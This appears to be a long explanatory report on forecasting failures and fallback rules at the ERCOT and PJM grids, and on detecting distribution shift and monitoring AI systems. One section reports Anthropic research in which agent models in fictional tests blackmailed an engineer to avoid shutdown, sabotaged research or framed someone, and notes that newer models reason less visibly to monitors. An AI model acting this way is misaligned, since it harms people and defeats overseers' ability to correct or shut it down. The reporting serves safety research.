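Operators could follow Silverstein's advice by reporting the largest misses and the coverage on extreme days separately. But extreme days are rare, so the results depend heavily on luck. A forecaster could also score well on coverage by always giving very wide intervals, so operators would need to report the width too. Britain's standard of four hours a year is especially hard to check, because one bad evening can use up the whole allowance and a year without a shortfall is weak evidence that the system meets it.

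## What should happen after a warning, and what does it cost?

A warning affects the grid only when someone changes the next day's plan. Operators have four main fallbacks. Forecasters can correct the forecast by hand or switch to a second model, and the control room can hold more reserve power or start plants days early. A fallback rule specifies in advance which of these replaces or limits a model that staff no longer trust.

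### Correcting the forecast by hand

Manual correction takes almost no resources and can start the same day. In March 2020, it removed most of one day's forecast error at PJM, because staff knew about the closures and the model had no input for them. Corrections based on a few days of recent errors are less reliable. The winners of the 2021 pandemic forecasting competition would have done slightly better without such corrections.

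Forecasters often know which way to correct but not by how much. During Winter Storm Elliott, ERCOT dealt with this for wind and solar power by switching to a more cautious forecast that it already had. Its usual forecast is the level that output has an even chance of exceeding. On December 22, 2022, staff meteorologists warned that this might be too high, so ERCOT used a lower level that output should exceed 80% of the time, and kept it until the highest loads had passed on December 24. At the evening peak on December 22, the usual wind forecast would have been slightly too high. The cautious one was too low, which is the safer error. Clouds kept solar output below both forecasts, but the cautious one was closer.

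Some operators tend to forecast too much demand all year. An ERCOT spokesperson told S&P Global that its day-ahead load forecast is usually higher than the actual load. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy said that grid operators typically overestimate demand because this leaves more plants committed, even though some of them aren't needed. A permanent margin covers ordinary forecast errors, but it did not cover the errors during Winter Storm Elliott.

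### ERCOT's backup forecast in December 2022

On December 6, 2022, ERCOT began using an upgraded version of its main forecasting software. The supplier is Itron, whose software forecasts about 65% of the peak load of North America's nine grid operators. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, later said the improvements included better forecasts in extreme weather and a free choice among raw weather models. But the new version also handled holidays differently, and ERCOT's models began to subtract the usual holiday drop in load twice.

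Staff noticed the problem in the days before the storm. The forecasts for December 23 and 24 were "obviously too low", according to ERCOT's report, so its forecasters could reject them without waiting for metered load. They switched to backup forecasts from outside vendors.

The backup forecasts were too low as well. According to Opheim, the backup system, from General Electric (GE), had higher errors than a working Itron system would have had, and it could use only one weather provider. That limit mattered because the weather forecasts were changing a lot from one run to the next. ERCOT describes the backup as less sophisticated than its own models, but better than those models with the holiday fault.

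ERCOT blamed a change in the vendor's software, but the vendors gave different accounts to S&P Global. "This was not an issue with the software," said Frank Monforte, Itron's director of forecasting solutions. He understood that ERCOT had not had a chance to test the enhancements thoroughly and therefore chose other forecasts. A GE spokesperson was confident that the company's software delivers accurate forecasts even in extreme weather, and said GE was helping ERCOT to configure its components properly.

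These accounts conflict less than they seem to. ERCOT's list of corrective actions includes better testing of upgrades, which supports Monforte's point about testing. The list doesn't show whether the double counting was a mistake in Itron's code or in the way ERCOT's models used a new feature.

The backup's record was also mixed. It presumably produced the day-ahead forecasts for December 23, 24 and 25, which were about 4%, 1.5% and 4% too low. Grid operators usually aim for an error of no more than 3%.

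Reserves covered the rest. ERCOT had more than 72 GW of capacity committed for the evening of December 23, mostly because plant owners had decided to run. That morning it also called on up to 3.2 GW of plants that it keeps offline as a reserve. The reserves that can respond fastest never fell below 4,052 MW, which is above the 2,300 MW level at which ERCOT declares its first level of emergency. The wholesale price briefly reached $4,467 per megawatt-hour.

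### What a backup needs

A second model is most useful if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose each model fails badly on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both models fail on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose half of each model's failures happen on the same days of extreme cold. Both then fail on at least one day in 200, or nearly twice a year. Each model's average error could be the same in both cases, so an operator has to score the backup separately on the days when the main model failed.

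Giving the backup its own data is one way to make its failures less like the main system's. Using a different vendor's software doesn't help much if both systems receive the same wrong weather forecast or learned from the same three mild winters. The backup also needs more than one weather provider, so that it has another forecast to use when one provider is wrong. After Elliott, ERCOT decided to buy more raw weather models and a new external load forecast.

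The December fault also shows why a few weeks of normal operation are a poor test. No major US holiday fell between December 6 and Christmas, so the new version could have forecast well every day until then despite the error. Rerunning it on a past Christmas would have exposed the double counting in an afternoon. ERCOT has since added holidays and other unusual conditions to its upgrade tests. An operator can also keep the previous version ready to run until the new one has forecast a holiday and a cold spell.

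The backup also has to work in the conditions that disable the main model. ERCOT's main model was disabled by a software fault during severe cold. Any independent code would have avoided the fault, but ERCOT's backup handled severe cold poorly. ERCOT therefore planned to develop load models specifically for extreme cold. Because such days are rare, these models will have little training data and will be hard to test.

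### The US rule for extreme cold

A US reliability standard now requires grid operators to prepare a fallback for extreme cold. NERC wrote the standard, TOP-002-5, after Winter Storm Uri, and FERC (2024) approved it. It took effect in October 2025, so Winter Storm Fern was its first severe test. The new part, Requirement R8, applies to every body that balances supply and demand in an area, and each must have three methods in place:

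- A way to identify an extreme cold weather period in its own area.
- A way to set an adequate reserve margin for that period. It has to consider how plants performed in earlier cold spells, including their availability, fuel stocks, start-up problems, ability to switch fuels and environmental limits.
- A way to produce an hourly forecast for the next five days that takes in demand, weather, plant schedules, trade with neighbouring grids and reserves.

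The trigger is whatever the operator's first method defines as extreme cold. The standard sets no national temperature threshold and no minimum reserve in megawatts. NERC's *Extreme Cold Weather Preparedness Technical Rationale and Justification for TOP-002-5* (2023) defends this by citing differences between operators. In 2020, 14 had peak loads below 200 MW and two had peak loads above 100,000 MW. A uniform temperature threshold would also make little sense because 10°F (−12°C) is routine in Minnesota and an emergency in Texas.

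The five-day forecast suits the gas market, where an operator may have to decide on Friday which plants will run on Tuesday. NERC gives loads above forecast as one reason for the standard, but the reserve requirement makes operators account, at a minimum, only for problems with power plants. Operators may add forecast error to their own method for setting the reserve margin, and after Elliott they have good reason to.

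A cold-weather trigger also misses shifts that cold doesn't cause. In October 2026, PJM issued alerts because unusually warm autumn weather had raised demand while plants were down for maintenance, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Operations Update* (2026). PJM already had a broader trigger by then. The American Public Power Association reported that in June 2026 PJM introduced a "Capacity Advisory", which it issues when projected conditions indicate an approaching shortfall, whatever the cause.

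Neither trigger can replace the other. A projected shortfall depends on the load forecast, so a forecast that is far too low, as PJM's was during Elliott, can hide the shortfall. A temperature threshold doesn't depend on the load model, so it would still work.

### PJM's precautions in January 2026

PJM's main precaution during Fern was to order plants to run before the day-ahead market had chosen them. If the market price doesn't cover such a plant's costs, PJM pays the difference, known as uplift, and charges it to the market's users. Uplift reached $805 million in the ten days from January 24. Similar precautions cost $53.5 million in January 2024, according to RTO Insider's *PJM*. Five days of cold in January 2025 brought $332 million of uplift, according to *2025 Polar Vortex* (Romero Luna, 2025), written for PJM's independent market monitor.

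PJM's first reason was the gas market. Before a long weekend, traders sell gas for several days as a single package, and pipelines may require plants to burn it at a steady rate. In Romero Luna's example from January 2025, PJM needed a plant only for the peak on Wednesday at 8 a.m., but had to order it on Friday morning to run for 96 hours, from Saturday to Wednesday. If PJM had waited until Tuesday, there might have been no gas to buy.

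The second reason was that many plants can't start in severe cold, even if they can keep running once started. In a 2025 survey, plants with a total capacity of about 9,000 MW had a lowest reliable starting temperature between 10°F and 20°F (−12°C and −7°C). For another 30,000 MW, it was between 0°F and 10°F. It is safest to start such plants before the cold arrives.

PJM was also worried about oil supplies, because many plants burn oil when gas runs short. It asked oil-fired turbines with 32 hours of fuel or less to hold back for an emergency, and about 90 units with a combined 5 GW of capacity did so. PJM itself had forecast a record load.

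Mills (2026), the chair of PJM's board, defended the result in a letter to a group of electricity retailers that had complained about the bill. He wrote that PJM had stayed reliable through a historically long cold spell partly because it had secured these slow-starting plants. He shared the concern about uplift and wanted the cost of such decisions to appear in market prices instead.

The market monitor agrees that PJM had to act early but objects to the rules that made this necessary. PJM pays plants throughout the year to be available when it needs them. Romero Luna points out that a plant can collect these payments even if it takes 48 hours to start, can't start below 10°F or holds only 24 hours of fuel. The owner is supposed to bear the risk of the plant failing in a storm, but PJM removes much of that risk by starting the plant early at customers' expense.

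The monitor proposes two options. PJM could require paid plants either to start within about 16 hours or to be already running when it issues an alert. Otherwise, it should accept that it will keep committing plants early and write down the process, including the criteria for using it. The second option amounts to a proper fallback rule, and PJM and the monitor are working on one.

The monitor is sceptical about moving the cost into prices, because every plant would receive the higher price, not only those that needed help. It roughly estimates that raising the energy price by $200 per megawatt-hour during Fern would have cut uplift by $300–340 million but increased energy costs by $5.9 billion.

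*PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’* (Howland, 2026) reports that the utility Monongahela Power wants $145 million back and contends that the advance scheduling may have broken PJM's own rules. In October 2026, PJM was asking FERC to dismiss the complaint.

### What the $805 million did and didn't buy

The $805 million does not appear to be the cost of a load forecast that was too high, based on PJM's figures for the four coldest working days. The day-ahead market schedules only enough plants to meet buyers' bids, and PJM commits more if its own forecast is higher than those bids.

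| Date | Buyers' bids, morning peak | PJM's forecast, morning peak | Day's actual peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | 137.2 GW | 147.2 GW | 136.4 GW |
| January 28 | 133.2 GW | 144.4 GW | 136.6 GW |
| January 29 | 135.9 GW | 141.4 GW | 139.0 GW |
| January 30 | 132.6 GW | 141.7 GW | 138.5 GW |

On January 27, the bids alone would have covered the load, though not PJM's exports and reserves. On the other three days, load was 3 to 6 GW above the bids, so the grid needed some of the extra plants even though the forecast was too high every time.

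PJM charged $676 million of the uplift to two groups. It charged about $105 million, or 16%, to parties whose actual use or output deviated from their day-ahead schedules, and the rest to all load and exports. According to Romero Luna's 2025 presentation, when PJM commits plants after the day-ahead market, the first group's charges mostly cover plants needed to meet forecast load plus reserves, and the second group's cover plants needed for reliability. In January 2025 the first group's share was only 2%.

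The 16% does not measure what the forecast error cost. Accountants sort the payments by PJM's stated reason for each commitment, and a forecast of record load makes every reliability risk look worse. High fuel prices also added to the bill, with gas above $100 per million British thermal units at some trading points. PJM would have started many of these plants early even with a perfect load forecast, because their operators still had to buy gas by Friday and start the plants before the cold.

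It is just as hard to tell how much the precautions helped. Fuel problems put about 9,500 MW of plants out of action at the worst moment of Elliott, compared with about 1,600 MW at the worst moment of Fern, and Romero Luna credits PJM's precautions for the drop. But Fern was also less cold at its worst, and gas production in the Northeast fell by about 5%, compared with 30% during Elliott. PJM thinks gas companies have prepared their equipment better since Elliott. Outages from equipment trouble also fell, from 28,000 MW to 18,000 MW. Buying gas early can't explain that, although starting plants before the cold might explain part of it.

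None of these improvements comes from a better load forecast. Committing plants early protects against failures to start or obtain fuel, and would do so even if operators knew demand exactly.

The precautions also change the data that planners will use next time. Monitoring Analytics' *IMM Response to PJM’s Memo* (2025) argues that PJM should drop the plant failures of 2014 and 2022 from its planning models, because PJM no longer runs the grid as it did then. PJM replied that dropping them would be "dangerously optimistic". It accepts that its new approach has helped, but says it is impossible to know exactly how much.

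The monitor's best evidence is that plants failed less often on several days that were colder than Elliott, so temperature alone doesn't determine the failure rate. But the monitor concedes that early commitments may not prevent breakdowns once a plant is running. That is a reason to adjust the old records for the new practice instead of deleting them. A planner who sees few failures under a precaution might conclude that the risk is gone and drop the precaution.

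### When is a false alarm worth paying for?

An operator can decide when to fall back by comparing costs, even if most alarms are false. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $C$ the cost of falling back and $L$ the loss that the fallback averts in a real shift. Falling back pays on average if

$$
pL > C,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}.
$$

Take a grid with invented numbers. Two real shifts occur each year, each lasting a day. A daily alarm catches 90% of them and also goes off on 2% of the 363 normal days. That gives 1.8 real alarms and 7.3 false ones in an average year, so

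$$
p=\frac{1.8}{1.8+7.26}\approx 20\%.
$$

Only about one alarm in five is real. If falling back costs $5 million and averts a loss of $200 million, the break-even probability is 5/200, or 2.5%, and the operator should act on every alarm. These are the yearly costs of several policies:

| Policy | Fallbacks | Cost of fallbacks | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fall back | 0 | $0 | $400 million | $400 million |
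| Fall back every day | 365 | $1,825 million | $0 | $1,825 million |
| Act on the alarm | 9.1 | $45 million | $40 million | $85 million |
| Act on a more sensitive alarm | 20.1 | $100 million | $20 million | $120 million |

The more sensitive alarm catches 95% of shifts but also goes off on 5% of normal days. It prevents another $20 million in losses but adds $55 million in fallback costs, so the extra sensitivity isn't worth it here, though it would be if $L$ were large enough.

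The calculation assumes that staff act on every alarm, but after a run of false alarms they may start to ignore them. If they respond to only half, the yearly total rises from $85 million to $243 million, even though the detector works as well as before. This is a practical reason to set the rule in advance, and to tell staff beforehand that four in five alarms will be false.

It also assumes that the fallback works. If the fallback averts only a fraction $e$ of the loss, the condition becomes $peL>C$. In this example, $e$ has to be at least 13%. A backup model that fails in the same storms as the main one could avert less than that, and the operator would then pay for false alarms while getting little protection when an alarm is correct.

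An expensive fallback requires stronger evidence that the alarm is real. If each fallback costs $50 million, the break-even probability is 25%, and the alarm alone no longer justifies acting. Suppose the operator adds a second check that confirms 80% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. About 1.4 real and 0.7 false alarms remain each year, so $p$ rises to 66%. The operator then spends $108 million a year to avert $288 million in losses. This works only if the second check has different causes of error from the first. Two checks that rely on the same weather forecast will often be wrong together.

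PJM also starts with inexpensive notices and makes costly commitments only if the risk grows. In the cold spell of January 16–21, 2026, it issued cold weather alerts but ordered no gas plants to start early, and it had enough power. A few days later, with a longer and colder spell forecast, it took further measures.

By the same arithmetic, if the January precautions cost $805 million and a serious emergency had a 10% chance of happening without them, they were worth the money only if the emergency would have caused more than $8 billion in losses. The true cost was probably lower, because some of these plants would have run and received uplift anyway. The losses from an emergency are harder to price. During Uri, according to FERC, more than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died.

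## Do language models and AI agents signal that they are out of distribution?

Language models and AI agents give some signs that they are out of distribution, but no single sign is dependable. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and it can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In tests from autumn 2026, when two leading models didn't have the right answer, they gave a wrong one at least half the time. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can also run commands or send emails.

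### Training data without an edge

Before Winter Storm Elliott, PJM could have compared the forecast temperatures with three years of training data. The same check is much harder for a language model, because the training text is vast and developers often don't disclose what it includes. When they don't, outsiders can't search it for the most similar past case.

Even with full access, it isn't obvious what should count as "near" the training text. Almost any long request is a new string of words, yet most are easy to answer. Questions about people's birthdays are common, but the training text may never mention a particular person's birthday. A check for unfamiliar inputs could easily flag a long request that the model can handle and pass a birthday question that it may get wrong.

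Changes in facts also cause concept shift. After an election, a question about who holds an office has a new correct answer even though its wording is the same. The input looks normal, as the inputs to electricity forecasts did during lockdowns.

The outputs of language models and agents are also harder to compare than load forecasts. A load forecast is one number, so an operator can subtract it from the metered load or from a second model's forecast. But two correct answers to a question may share hardly any words, and two agents may repair the same program with different commands. Agents also take many steps, so small uncertainties at each step can add up to a large uncertainty about the result. If each of 50 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 61%.

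### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Developers first train a language model to imitate a large body of text (pretraining), then shape how it answers people (post-training). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every training text were true.

Their proof compares writing a valid statement with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. The judge faces a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. It accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of possible errors and $|\mathcal V|$ the number of valid statements. Then

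$$
\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta .
$$

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements with how often those statements actually occur. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after pretraining.

If a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the judge's threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is just below that, the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the mixture. Because it accepts no date, $\delta$ is zero and the bound is $1-1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

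Good calibration doesn't prevent these errors, because a model can assign the right probabilities to the possible dates and still give a wrong one. The paper offers a rule of thumb for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

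A model that always answers "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless for imitating text. Post-training could teach a model to give that answer only when it should, if something inside the model distinguishes what it has learned from what it is making up.

### Signals of a guess

The easiest signal to compute is the probability the model gives to its text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate. If it spreads its probability over many dates, each gets little. But a date it has learned perfectly can also get a low probability if there are several ways to write it. For example, the model might give half the probability to "30 September" and half to "September 30", so neither looks certain.

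A user can also ask the model how confident it is. The model generates that reply the same way it generates the answer, so the reply can be wrong for the same reasons.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing, even if its wording varies, as long as somebody can tell which answers mean the same thing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. The correct date is in autumn. The model never declined to answer, but the disagreement between its answers showed that it was guessing.

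Repetition worked less well when the same model was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten independent trials, but the correct answer is 1. Comparing answers doesn't reveal an error they all share, so comparing two load models won't reveal that both subtract too much for a cold holiday.

Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a model's answer will be right. The probe uses the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that both these activations and a model's replies to questions about its own certainty contain information about whether its answers will be right. But a probe is also trained on data, so it can be out of distribution too. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict which questions they could answer. The predictions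 generalized only partly to new kinds of task and were poorly calibrated there.

Older classifiers had a similar problem. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted images and text classifiers on topics missing from their training data. Calibration worsened as the shift grew for every method tested, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably predict good calibration under shift. Combining several separately trained networks helped most. These classifiers chose from a fixed list of labels, which makes their confidence much easier to check than that of a model writing free text.

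Conformal methods can turn any of these signals into a threshold for answering, but they need checked answers to similar questions, and their guarantee weakens when the questions change.

### How often models answer when they should decline

Declining to answer is the signal most users would notice. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures it with 3,000 factual questions in areas such as law, health, business and software. Models answer each question once, in their own words.

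The firm's "hallucination rate" has a specific definition, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives as

$$
\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}} .
$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so it excludes correct answers. A model could bring the rate to zero by declining to answer all of those questions.

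Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported the rate as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at their maximum effort setting and the Google models at "high".

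These percentages are easy to misread. Opus 5.5 did not get half of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and this makes it possible to work out roughly how often each model was wrong overall:

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
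| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

Excluding partial answers, about one in five of Opus 5.5's answers were wrong, compared with one in 14 for Carbon. But Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than either Google model. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, just as the value of a grid alarm depends on the cost of a fallback.

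A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another while making fewer errors. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 50%. Another answers 40 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 48, for a rate of 20%.

The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct answers, and doesn't reflect how sure the model sounded. A low rate shows that a model often declines when it can't answer. But because the benchmark doesn't sort questions by familiarity, the rate can't show whether the model would keep declining in a field its developers never tested.

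Companies' own hallucination figures can differ greatly from results on AA-Omniscience. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The reported hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in one from later the same afternoon. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. The same model's rate on AA-Omniscience was 50%. The tests differ, and a hallucination rate means little without the questions and the denominator. Even on AA-Omniscience, Opus 5.5's rate would be 17% instead of 50% if the denominator were all questions.

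### Does scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues blame how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so developers who optimise for these scores will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues compare these models to students who bluff in an exam.

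Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and would guess the other 40 correctly one time in ten:

| | Declines the 40 | Guesses the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 64 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 64% |
| Net score | 60 | 28 |

Accuracy favours the guesser and the net score favours the other model by a wide margin. More generally, if a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing pays on average when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

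$$
p-(1-p)\,c>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.
$$

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, as in the net score, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of nine points, only when it is more than 90% sure.

Kalai and colleagues don't think extra hallucination tests will solve the problem, because the main leaderboards would still reward guessing. They want those leaderboards to change their scoring. Artificial Analysis (2026) has partly done this. In the version of its main Intelligence Index that it announced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. In the example above, the model that declines would get 11 of those 15 points and the model that guesses would get 6.4.

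By the same weights, lowering GPT-6.2 Astra's rate from 59% to 11% would add 2.4 points to its Index score if its accuracy stayed the same, more than the one-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 in November. The Index therefore rewards a lower rate, but better results elsewhere can easily outweigh that reward, since Astra ranked second overall with a 59% rate.

A good objection to penalising wrong answers everywhere is that attempts which might fail are useful in some work. Artificial Analysis (2025) raised this when it launched the benchmark, giving the example of coding a new feature, although it made much the same argument as Kalai and colleagues about factual questions. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work, but a made-up legal precedent gives no such feedback. The penalty should therefore depend on how easily somebody can catch the error. If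 an agent can delete files or send money, even an error caught immediately may be impossible to undo.

Scoring also can't be the whole explanation. The leading companies compete on many of the same benchmarks, but their models' hallucination rates ranged from 4% to 59%. Argon's low accuracy fits the theory that caution lowers a model's score, though probably by only a few points. If Argon had guessed on every question it declined and been right one time in ten, its accuracy would have risen by about five points, still well below Opus 5.5's.

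### When trained behaviour doesn't carry over

A model can have its facts right and still act badly in an unfamiliar situation. Post-training teaches behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, through examples. Whether the model behaves the same way in situations unlike those examples depends on what it learned from them.

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, when acting as agents in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. That training had been good enough for chat, but when the models acted as agents, they reverted to patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

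The researchers first tried to fix the problem by training Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. They then tried data in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The rates below are averages over three tests, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
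|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of the right action alone did surprisingly little. Adding the reasons for the action worked much better, and the advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 of the text. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and misbehaviour was 19% without this rewriting.

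Models trained on the advice data also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved test scores without improving results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like dilemmas risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. An adaptive load model can similarly make distribution shift harder to detect when it keeps its errors too small to set off an alarm.

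Other training also carried over. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training helped too, even though the model never needed the tools. Varied training data evidently matters, much as it helps a load model to be trained on both a cold snap and a holiday.

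The experiments used mainly older and smaller models, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. Such results are a weaker guide to behaviour in real use when models identify the situation as a likely test.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging summary of Anthropic's experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who were looking for methods that generalise and whose first attempt generalised poorly.

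Another experiment helps explain why good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how a model will behave in new situations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. Similarly, a filter on the toy grid could fit the lockdown load at 10°C in two ways that gave very different forecasts at −5°C.

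Asking a model which values it has learned isn't enough to establish what they are. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5.

The models that chose blackmail often gave a visible warning. In one example, the model wrote that using the engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail" and then argued that the stakes justified it. Anyone reading this text before the email went out could have blocked it. Lindsey expects this kind of warning to become less reliable, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor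 models' activations directly.

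## How can an AI system be monitored when correct answers come late or never?

A grid's meters record the true load within hours, so an operator can score every forecast with little extra effort. But a language model's legal advice, an agent's code or a bank's decision to refuse a loan may never be checked. Companies that run such systems need substitutes for correct answers, and each depends on an assumption that a distribution shift can break.

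### What a random audit can detect

The most direct substitute is to pick cases at random and have people check them. Let $p_0$ be the system's normal error rate and $p_1$ the higher rate that the auditor wants to detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the auditor has to check about

$$
n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2
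$$

cases. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, $n$ is about 390. The auditor would expect about 8 errors if nothing had changed and about 16 after the rise, and would raise the alarm at 13 or more. A grid's meters supply 390 hourly labels in just over 16 days.

| Normal error rate | Rate to detect | Cases to check | Work at five minutes per case |
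|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 390 | 33 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 670 hours |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 800,000 | 67,000 hours |

These figures are optimistic because the formula treats the normal rate as known. If the auditor has to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 900 cases instead of 390. Reviewers also miss errors, and if they catch only 70%, the auditor needs about 560 cases instead of 390. An auditor who repeats the check every week will also raise more false alarms, unless the test accounts for the repeated checks, as the sequential tests for forecast errors do.

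### Rare, severe failures

To detect a doubling of the error rate, an auditor needs to check enough cases to expect about eight errors at the normal rate. This is practical when errors are common, but not when they are very rare. If a severe failure happens once in 10,000 cases, an audit of 390 cases has less than a 4% chance of including one.

An audit that finds no severe failures is weak reassurance. If an auditor checks 390 cases and finds none, they can be 95% confident only that the severe failure rate is below about one in 130. In a system that handles a million cases a year, that limit still allows more than 7,000 severe failures.

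Reviewers' false positives add to the problem. If one case in 1,000 is a real failure and reviewers wrongly flag 1% of the good ones, they will report about ten false failures for every real one.

Auditors can get by with fewer checks if they look where failures are likely. Suppose a filter marks 1% of cases as risky, such as those where an agent deletes files, and half of all failures fall in that group. If the overall failure rate is 0.1%, the rate among the marked cases is 5%, and about 150 checks are enough to detect a doubling there. But those checks can't detect a rise in failures that the filter misses, so auditors still need to check some cases at random. For the worst failures, a single confirmed case may be reason enough to act, so people need a way to report one.

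### Outcomes that arrive late

Some labels do arrive, but long after the prediction. The hospital model that Nguyen and colleagues monitored predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so nobody can confirm a correct prediction of survival for two weeks. Credit scoring also lacks immediate labels, as *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) points out, and the wait can be much longer. A lender that judges its model by defaults within a year has to wait a year for complete results, and may keep making bad loans in the meantime.

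The first labels to arrive can also be unrepresentative. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients die, with the deaths spread evenly over the 14 days. After a week, the hospital knows of 25 deaths but can't yet confirm any 14-day survivors. If it scored only the settled cases, the death rate would appear to be 100% instead of 5%.

Other labels never arrive because the decision prevents the outcome. A lender doesn't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A patient who receives antibiotics after an alarm may never become seriously ill, so a correct alarm can look false. The Texas blackouts similarly removed labels from the load data.

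Even prompt outcomes help only if somebody compares them with the predictions and then replaces the model. EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. Its developers fitted the original version to patients from 1995. Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) published the replacement, *EuroSCORE II*, and reported that 3.9% of patients in a large 2010 sample had died, whereas the original formula predicted 5.8% and a later version of it 7.6%. Both overestimated the risk because surgery had improved. Surgeons had noticed this years earlier, but the replacement came about 17 years after the original data. Meanwhile, a hospital with 5% mortality could look better than expected even though it was worse than average.

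### Complaints, reversals and a sepsis alarm

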